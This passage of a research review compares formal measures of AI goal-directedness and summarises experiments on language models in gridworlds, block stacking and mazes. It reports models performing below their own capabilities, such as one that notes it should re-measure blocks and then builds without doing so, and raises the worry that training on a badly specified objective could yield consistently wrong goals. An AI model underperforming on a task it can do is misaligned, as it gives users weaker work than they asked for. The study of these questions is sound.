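MEG has the opposite weakness, because it measures behaviour only in the circumstances that actually occur. A mouse that follows the smell by reflex and one that would learn to compensate for a moving floor both score 0.693 in an ordinary corridor, but only the second is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. That definition does not depend on how many mistakes an adapting mouse makes, so neither result can be calculated from the other.

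MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG again after changing the environment might fix this. We would need to use the signed version of MEG. If the floor carries the reflex mouse away from the cheese every time, its policy becomes the worst possible for getting cheese, but its unsigned MEG is still 0.693. The signed version gives this mouse −0.693 and the mouse that adapts +0.693.

### A Rényi version of MEG

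The following illustration is this reference's own. Suppose a system makes one choice among three actions, and utility can be any function of the action. Some utility function will then predict the policy perfectly. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is minus the policy's Shannon entropy, so

MEG = ln 3 − Shannon entropy.

What happens if we put min-entropy in its place? For the two distributions P and Q that majorization couldn't rank, now read as policies, the order reverses:

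| Policy | ln 3 − Shannon entropy (MEG) | ln 3 − min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.148 | 0.588 |
| Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.405 | 0.405 |

P looks like the behaviour of something that wants the first action but often makes mistakes, and Q like that of something that always avoids the third action and is indifferent between the other two. MEG measures how much knowing the goal improves our predictions on average, and by this measure Q is more goal-directed. The min-entropy version measures how much more often than chance we can guess the action. We can guess right 60% of the time for P and 50% for Q, against 33% by chance, so by this measure P is more goal-directed.

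Two measures can therefore use the same policy, possible goals and baseline and still rank systems differently by goal-directedness, only because they use different entropies. The ranking flips at an entropy order of about 3.6, but the example doesn't show which ranking is right. Because the example allows goals about the actions themselves, the numbers measure how predictable a system is rather than whether it pursues a goal.

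With a fixed goal, we would have to choose an entropy to select the model policies and a function to score their predictions. MEG uses Shannon entropy and a logarithm. For a single decision, we could replace Shannon entropy with Rényi entropy of any positive order and keep the logarithm without losing any of the four theorems above. Their proofs need only that the model policies have the highest entropy at each level of utility and that the uniform policy has the highest entropy of all, which is also true with Rényi entropy. So these theorems don't single out Shannon's formula, as the grouping condition for entropy does.

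### Missing links and partial ones

No one appears to have published a theorem on when MEG agrees with the definitions of Orseau, Kenton or Everitt and their colleagues, or on how much the results can differ. But some partial links follow easily from the formulas.

Everitt and colleagues compare a system's average score with the best it could achieve given its capabilities. If we use that score as the utility function, then for a fixed task MEG depends on the policy only through the same average. It also rises steadily as the average climbs above the level of random actions. So if two systems have the same capabilities and both do better than chance, MEG and Everitt and colleagues' measure, GD, rank them in the same order. For a mouse that can always locate the cheese and reaches it with probability x,

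GD = 2x − 1 and MEG = ln 2 − H(x, 1 − x).

GD and MEG diverge when capabilities differ, because only GD takes them into account. They also diverge when an agent performs worse than chance. For example, a mouse that could find the cheese but always avoids it has a GD of −1, which Everitt and colleagues call "anti-goal-directedness", but its MEG is maximal.

MEG is similarly linked to Orseau and colleagues' probability that a system is an agent, if the only "device" on the list is a fair coin. Suppose the mouse finds the cheese in 80 of 100 trials. With the earlier assumptions about its error rate, the odds that it is an agent are about 23 million to one. The logarithm of these odds is 17.0, or 0.170 per trial, and the per-trial figure tends to the MEG of 0.193 as the number of trials grows. But if the list also includes reflexes that can learn to go towards the cheese 80% of the time, they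 eventually predict the moves just as well, and the per-trial figure tends to 0.

Virgo and colleagues prove that two definitions of a good regulator are equivalent. By the first, a system is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps conditions within a "good set" forever, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. By the second, it is a good regulator if an observer can attribute beliefs and norms to it so that it always believes its norms are satisfied, and its beliefs change consistently with what it senses. To get from the first to the second, they start with a set of joint states of system and environment that lies within the good set and that the pair never leaves. They then say that the system, in each internal state, "believes" the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. The same steps work in reverse.

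This theorem does link the two definitions, but it holds partly because both are so permissive. Even a doorstop with one internal state qualifies, with a belief that never changes. The observer also chooses the good set, so we can't learn a system's goal from the theorem.

Jørgensen and colleagues connect descriptions of a system at two levels of detail. In some learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions to get a high score from a "critic", and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither aims to maximise the reward, but they prove that in a simple one-step case the pair is equivalent, at a coarser level, to a single agent that does. They also prove that no non-trivial agent can appear at the coarser level if none of the parts adapts to changes elsewhere and the coarser description keeps all the information on which the decision is based.

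### From behaviour to beliefs

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to find precise definitions of goals and beliefs. He compares two existing views of an agent that can be translated into each other up to one extra term. Economists usually describe an agent as maximising expected utility. Some neuroscientists instead describe it as an "active predictor" with a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. This agent chooses the policy with the lowest value of

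expected surprise under g − information it expects to gain.

If we define the utility of an observation as ln g, the first term is minus the expected utility. So the two views favour the same policy whenever all policies bring the same amount of information, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose a mouse has two possible moves. The first has an expected surprise of 0.5 and gives no information. The second has an expected surprise of 0.9 but reveals which of two equally likely places holds the cheese, which gives ln 2, or about 0.693, of information. The active predictor subtracts this information from the expected surprise, so it makes the second move, which scores 0.207 against 0.5 for the first. An agent maximising utility one step ahead makes the first move, because its expected utility is higher.

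Other theorems show what a successful agent must believe. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, with rare exceptions, we can recover an approximate causal model of an environment from the choices of any agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide range of changes to that environment. The proof uses the points at which these changes make the agent switch from one choice to another. Suppose one treatment can work only if a patient has a hidden condition, another can work only if the patient doesn't, and we vary the probability α that the condition is present. If a doctor who always makes the best choice switches treatments at α = 0.4, then 0.4 times the first treatment's cure rate in patients with the condition must equal 0.6 times the second's cure rate in patients without it. The second cure rate is therefore two-thirds of the first. Many such switches together determine the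 model.

The method requires us to know the agent's utility function. Levine notes that without it, behaviour alone can't determine both the agent's goal and its beliefs, even in principle. For example, a mouse that always goes left might like the left side, or it might want cheese and believe the cheese is always there.

### The closest parallel: three measures of power

The theorem most like those about entropy is about power rather than goal-directedness. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare three quantities:

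- Individual power measures how likely a person would be to attain each of a list of possible goals if they pursued it.
- Goal revelation is the number of bits that an observer learns about the person's goal by watching what happens.
- Empowerment is the most information that the person's actions could carry into future states of the world.

They prove that individual power sets a minimum for goal revelation, which can't exceed empowerment. For the minimum, they assume that all goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. If people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually identify a person's goal by seeing which one was attained. Since a goal affects the world only through actions, events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey.

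The reverse implications do not hold. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, and failures that don't reveal which goal was pursued, revelation is guaranteed to be at least 0.53 bits and is actually 0.9 bits. If the controls are rewired so that each goal produces the other's result, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but neither goal is ever attained. In another example, a board of seven switches unrelated to any of a person's four goals gives 9 bits of empowerment over three steps and no revelation. A helpful assistant gives only 3.7 bits of empowerment but lets the person attain every goal.

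Proved inequalities don't make the measures interchangeable, either. The inequalities held in every state of 1,000 simulated environments with 50 states each. But the same state had the most empowerment and the most revelation in only 57.8% of the environments. Revelation and its guaranteed minimum were highest in the same state in only 41.8%.

The formula for individual power, log₂ Σ C^ζ, resembles the one for Rényi entropy. Here C is the probability of attaining a goal and ζ is an adjustable exponent. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists axioms for such a measure, including that power over two independent games should be the sum of the powers over each. The resemblance to Rényi entropy is only partial, because the probabilities of attaining different goals don't have to add up to 1.

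### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score depends on the model we choose and so can't be objective. They conclude from two of their examples that the definition is too permissive unless qualified, but MEG is 0 in both because all policies have the same expected utility. In the first, there is no cheese in the maze, so every strategy for getting it is equally good, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. In the second, a mouse wants to reach a black hole and will fall into it whichever way it goes. This mouse could still have a goal that MEG misses.

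Their argument about the level of detail is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each is a different goal and can give a different score, as with the bowls of cheese and bread. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that if two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That is a serious practical problem, although it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

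Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against Xu and Rivera's method because that method uses a model's activations, not its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

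A quantity can still be useful if it depends on a choice of variables. Shannon entropy also depends on this choice when the outcome is continuous. If a length is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 metres, its entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 when we measure the length in metres and ln 200 = 5.298 when we measure it in centimetres. Multiplying any continuous variable by a adds ln |a| to its entropy.

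Changing how we describe the outcomes can even change which of two distributions has the higher entropy. Suppose one machine cuts square tiles with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and another cuts tiles with sides between 2 and 2.9 metres, with all lengths in each range equally likely. The first machine has the higher entropy if we measure the sides (0 against −0.105), but the second does if we measure the areas (1.48 against −0.307). Neither description is the correct one, but people don't generally conclude from this that entropy is a matter of opinion.

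Relative entropy solves this problem by comparing two distributions of the same variable, since a change of units affects both equally. MEG also makes a comparison, but its baseline treats all actions as equally likely, so the score depends on how we count actions. If there are two routes to the cheese and one away from it, a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.044 instead of 0.193, because random moves would now succeed two times in three.

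The reply to Rajcic and Søgaard therefore only partly succeeds. For entropy, we have an exact formula for how the value changes with the variable. For MEG, the theorem about distant targets gives an inequality in one special case, and otherwise we have to recalculate the score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry about interpretation by noting that a measure of this kind always refers to particular candidate goals, which makes the interpretation explicit. This removes the ambiguity from any single score but doesn't show how scores based on different choices are related.

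*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a broader claim than Rajcic and Søgaard. It argues that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame", which includes where we draw the system's boundary and which causal variables we use. Two reasonable choices of variables can lead to opposite answers. Physics has equations for converting measurements from one reference frame to another. The paper gives no such equations for agency, and it leaves even a precise mathematical construction of the frames to future research.

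## Experiments that measure goal-directedness

If two measures of goal-directedness ranked many different systems in the same order, an unproved theorem might explain the agreement. Any systems they ranked differently would show what such a theorem has to exclude. So far, researchers have mostly tested each measure on its own. The few comparisons are between two versions of one measure, or between a formal measure and something simpler, such as how often a model tries again.

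### Two versions of MEG in a gridworld

In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares between them. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. The agent receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a cliff square and −1 for entering any other square.

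They gave each policy two scores. The known-utility score asks how well the true rewards predict the policy. The unknown-utility score uses whichever utility function over squares predicts it best, and a small neural network searches for that function. They then widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
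| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores differ because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, however many there are. The true rewards make all the goal squares equally good, so they can't predict this preference, while a utility function that rewards only the nearest ones can. Suppose a mouse faces eight bowls and always takes the first. If only that bowl holds cheese, the goal "get cheese" predicts its choice exactly and scores ln 8 = 2.08. If four bowls hold cheese, the same goal leaves four options open and scores ln 8 − ln 4 = 0.69, while the goal "get the first bowl" still scores 2.08.

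In the first row of the table, the unknown-utility score is lower than the score for the true rewards, even though it is defined as a maximum over many utility functions. This can happen because the network's search can stop at a function that isn't the best, so its scores are lower bounds. If the network can represent the true rewards, its score in this row is at least 3.5 below the true maximum.

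In another experiment, the policies moved at random some fraction of the time. Both scores fell towards zero as that fraction rose, so random behaviour isn't goal-directed under either version. But the two scores were far apart for a policy that moved at random only one time in ten, which scored 2.4 with the true rewards and 26.1 with the best utility function.

This gap probably comes from the kind of mistakes the policies make. MEG's model policies make a mistake less often when it loses more utility, whereas these policies step off a cliff as readily as they take a harmless detour. Suppose a mouse makes two choices, each between two actions, and errs 5% of the time in both. If both mistakes lose the same amount of utility, its MEG is 0.99. If one loses 20 times as much as the other, its MEG is only 0.56, because no single β fits both error rates. A search over utility functions can avoid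 the problem by finding one in which both mistakes lose the same amount.

Orseau, McGill and Legg's definition assumes an agent that acts at random a fixed fraction of the time, however much utility this loses, as these policies do. It might therefore give them a high probability of being agents even where known-utility MEG is low. Nobody seems to have checked this, although the calculation would be small.

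Experiments in CliffWorld can show that MEG gives sensible results when the researchers already know a policy's goal, but not whether MEG would identify the goal of a system that nobody designed for the test.

### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Xu and Rivera tested their ratio G in even smaller worlds, with ten states and four actions. They trained their classifier on 10,000 of these worlds, half with an optimal policy and half with a random one. The most useful feature was whether the policy stays in its current state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and kept more states within reach.

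Earlier research had linked both features to power-seeking, so this is some evidence that G and measures of power identify similar policies. But Xu and Rivera chose the features by hand because they expected them to matter, and adding more features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points.

Their test on language models used copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token, and others from only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier trained on the activations of one set of copies could sort copies trained on different problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the other two kinds, as expected. The training signal therefore affects activations in a way that carries over to new data. Because the classifier's only labels were how each copy had been trained, its success doesn't show that the one-token copies have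 goals.

### Language models that stack blocks

In spring 2025 Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks. Each model had 30 runs per task and number of blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them with a noisy ruler.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
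- **Plan and execute:** do the same, but also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
- **Combined:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To separate capability from willingness, they tested each step of a task separately and simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder with the same abilities as the model. For the two-tower task, they measured how many arrangements the model could list, how accurately it could work out a tower's height, and how often it picked the best arrangement from a list.

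Most models did worse than their simulated builders, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built poor towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities.

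A model might also do worse on a larger task because it has to read more text. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the full task, so length doesn't fully explain the worse performance, though it may for Gemini 1.5 Flash in some conditions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little but didn't close the gap.

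The measure reflects more than skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. No model solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but two scored close to the maximum for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

The study also comes closer than any other to comparing different measures on the same language models. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues then added two tests modelled on studies of human motivation. In one, a tower of 15 blocks keeps falling and the model can rebuild it or give up. The models' persistence matched their goal-directedness scores, except for the three Gemini models among the eight tested. In the other, the researchers counted how many measurements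 a model takes before it reports a block's height. The median matched the scores for every model but Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean matched much less closely, because weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same measurement.

The formula doesn't guarantee the agreement on measurements. A model that measures more carefully when tested alone seems more capable, which lowers its goal-directedness score if its result on the full task stays the same. This makes the agreement more impressive, but it covers only eight models in one simulated world, and stronger models have since replaced all of them. Neither added test is one of the rival formal definitions.

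A low score also doesn't mean that a model lacks goals, because the scores apply only to the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to be brief and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals instead.

### Comparing behaviour with internal maps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which sees a complete text map of a maze and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The model was run ten times in each of 300 mazes, which varied in size and wall density.

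On average, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal, with a lower share in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model also did well when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the key opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71% against 76%), but with only about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be chance.

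The two versions of MEG would probably treat these detours differently. If we assume a utility function that rewards only reaching the goal, moves towards a useless key count as noise. A utility function that also rewards getting the key would predict some of these moves.

To find out what the model "believed" about the maze, the researchers trained a small network to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. It was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

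| Wall density | Moves that are best on the true map | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Agreement between the two maps | Mistakes that are best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 57.6% | 37.4% |

Averaged over all mazes, 82.5% of the moves were best on the decoded map, and the decoded and true maps agreed 83.9% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the true map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The paper concludes that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

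This is plausible for mazes with few walls, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The true map predicts the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map does, which is odd if the model acts on the decoded map. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a randomly distorted map would make some mistakes look correct, and we would need to know how many. When the researchers considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true map did, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

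Behaviour and internals matched least well in mazes with the most walls. They also diverged after the model had reasoned about its move. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a second decoder's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, that decoder predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance.

None of this shows that the decoded information causes the moves. The researchers tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in single layers, at the positions where they had read the maps, had no effect. The behaviour changed only when they replaced activations in all the layers at once, at the tokens for the maze itself or just before the answer. Decoded maps like these therefore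 aren't yet reliable enough to settle a disagreement between behavioural measures.

### Systematic and random errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

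One version of the split into bias and variance uses relative entropy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 in half of its attempts and 0.2 in the other half. Its average error, measured as surprise at the right answer, is 0.916. Averaging the logarithms of its predictions and rescaling gives (0.5, 0.5). The bias is the surprise at the right answer under this average, which is 0.693. The variance is the average relative entropy between (0.5, 0.5) and the individual predictions, which is 0.223. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.223/0.916, or 24%. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 every time has the same total error but no incoherence.

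Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error was random. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

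Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

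It's tempting to treat error-incoherence as the opposite of goal-directedness, but it isn't. The programming tasks used squared error. For a single test that a model passes with probability x, the total error is 1 − x, the variance is x(1 − x), and error-incoherence is simply x. Applied to mice that can always locate the cheese, the three measures give:

| Chance of reaching the cheese | MEG | Everitt and colleagues' GD | Error-incoherence |
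|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.98 | 99% |

The mouse that almost always gets the cheese is the most goal-directed, but its errors are also the most incoherent because its rare failures follow no pattern. Error-incoherence describes how a system fails, while the other two measures describe its overall behavior.

A consistent error doesn't have to come from a goal either, because a model that misreads a question the same way every time also has high bias. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model gets more capable.

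*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites findings that seem to show the opposite trend, with larger models having more consistent preferences and reasoning reducing incoherence, though capable models still show a lot of it. The results are compatible because a model can have stable preferences and still make erratic mistakes on hard problems. Hägele and colleagues also found that, although attempts that happened to run long were more incoherent, giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced its error-incoherence in most cases.

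### What a comparison of the definitions would need

No published study appears to apply two of the rival formal definitions to the same systems. *Defining AI Agents* describes the evaluation of agents as siloed, and newer work tends to add measures without comparing them to the old ones. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), for example, rates six AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions but doesn't calculate any of the formal measures. It finds that the systems act on their own within a task but stay dormant between tasks.

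Researchers could first compare the definitions in the maze experiment. Because the whole maze is visible and the best moves are easy to compute, they could calculate both MEG and the probability that the model is an agent from recorded runs. Everitt and colleagues' measure would need separate tests of whether the model can read the map and plan a route. For Kenton and colleagues' definition, researchers could make "left" move the agent right and see whether the model adapts. All the definitions would have to use the same candidate goals, or differences between goals would look like differences between definitions.

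The choice of systems matters more than the choice of maze. If the sample consists of random policies and nearly perfect ones, almost any measures will agree. The sample should include systems on which the measures are likely to disagree: a fixed reflex that happens to work, a weak system that performs as well as its capabilities allow, a strong one that stops early, and one that reliably avoids the goal. If systems have equal capabilities and do better than chance on a fixed task, MEG and GD must rank them the same way when both use the task's score as the utility, so a mismatch there would point to a mistake in the measurements.

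Researchers would also have to show that two measures don't agree only because more capable models score higher on both. They would need more than a handful of models, because with eight, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that different measures of a model's wellbeing converge as models get larger. The same might be true of measures of goal-directedness, and experiments could test this. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a proof that empowerment sets a minimum for a system's average discounted reward if rewards are spread uniformly over states. With such a minimum, an experiment can check how close real systems come to it instead of just looking for a correlation.

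However, a strong correlation wouldn't replace a theorem. Shannon entropy and min-entropy would probably correlate well over a large random sample of distributions, but they rank (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) in opposite orders.
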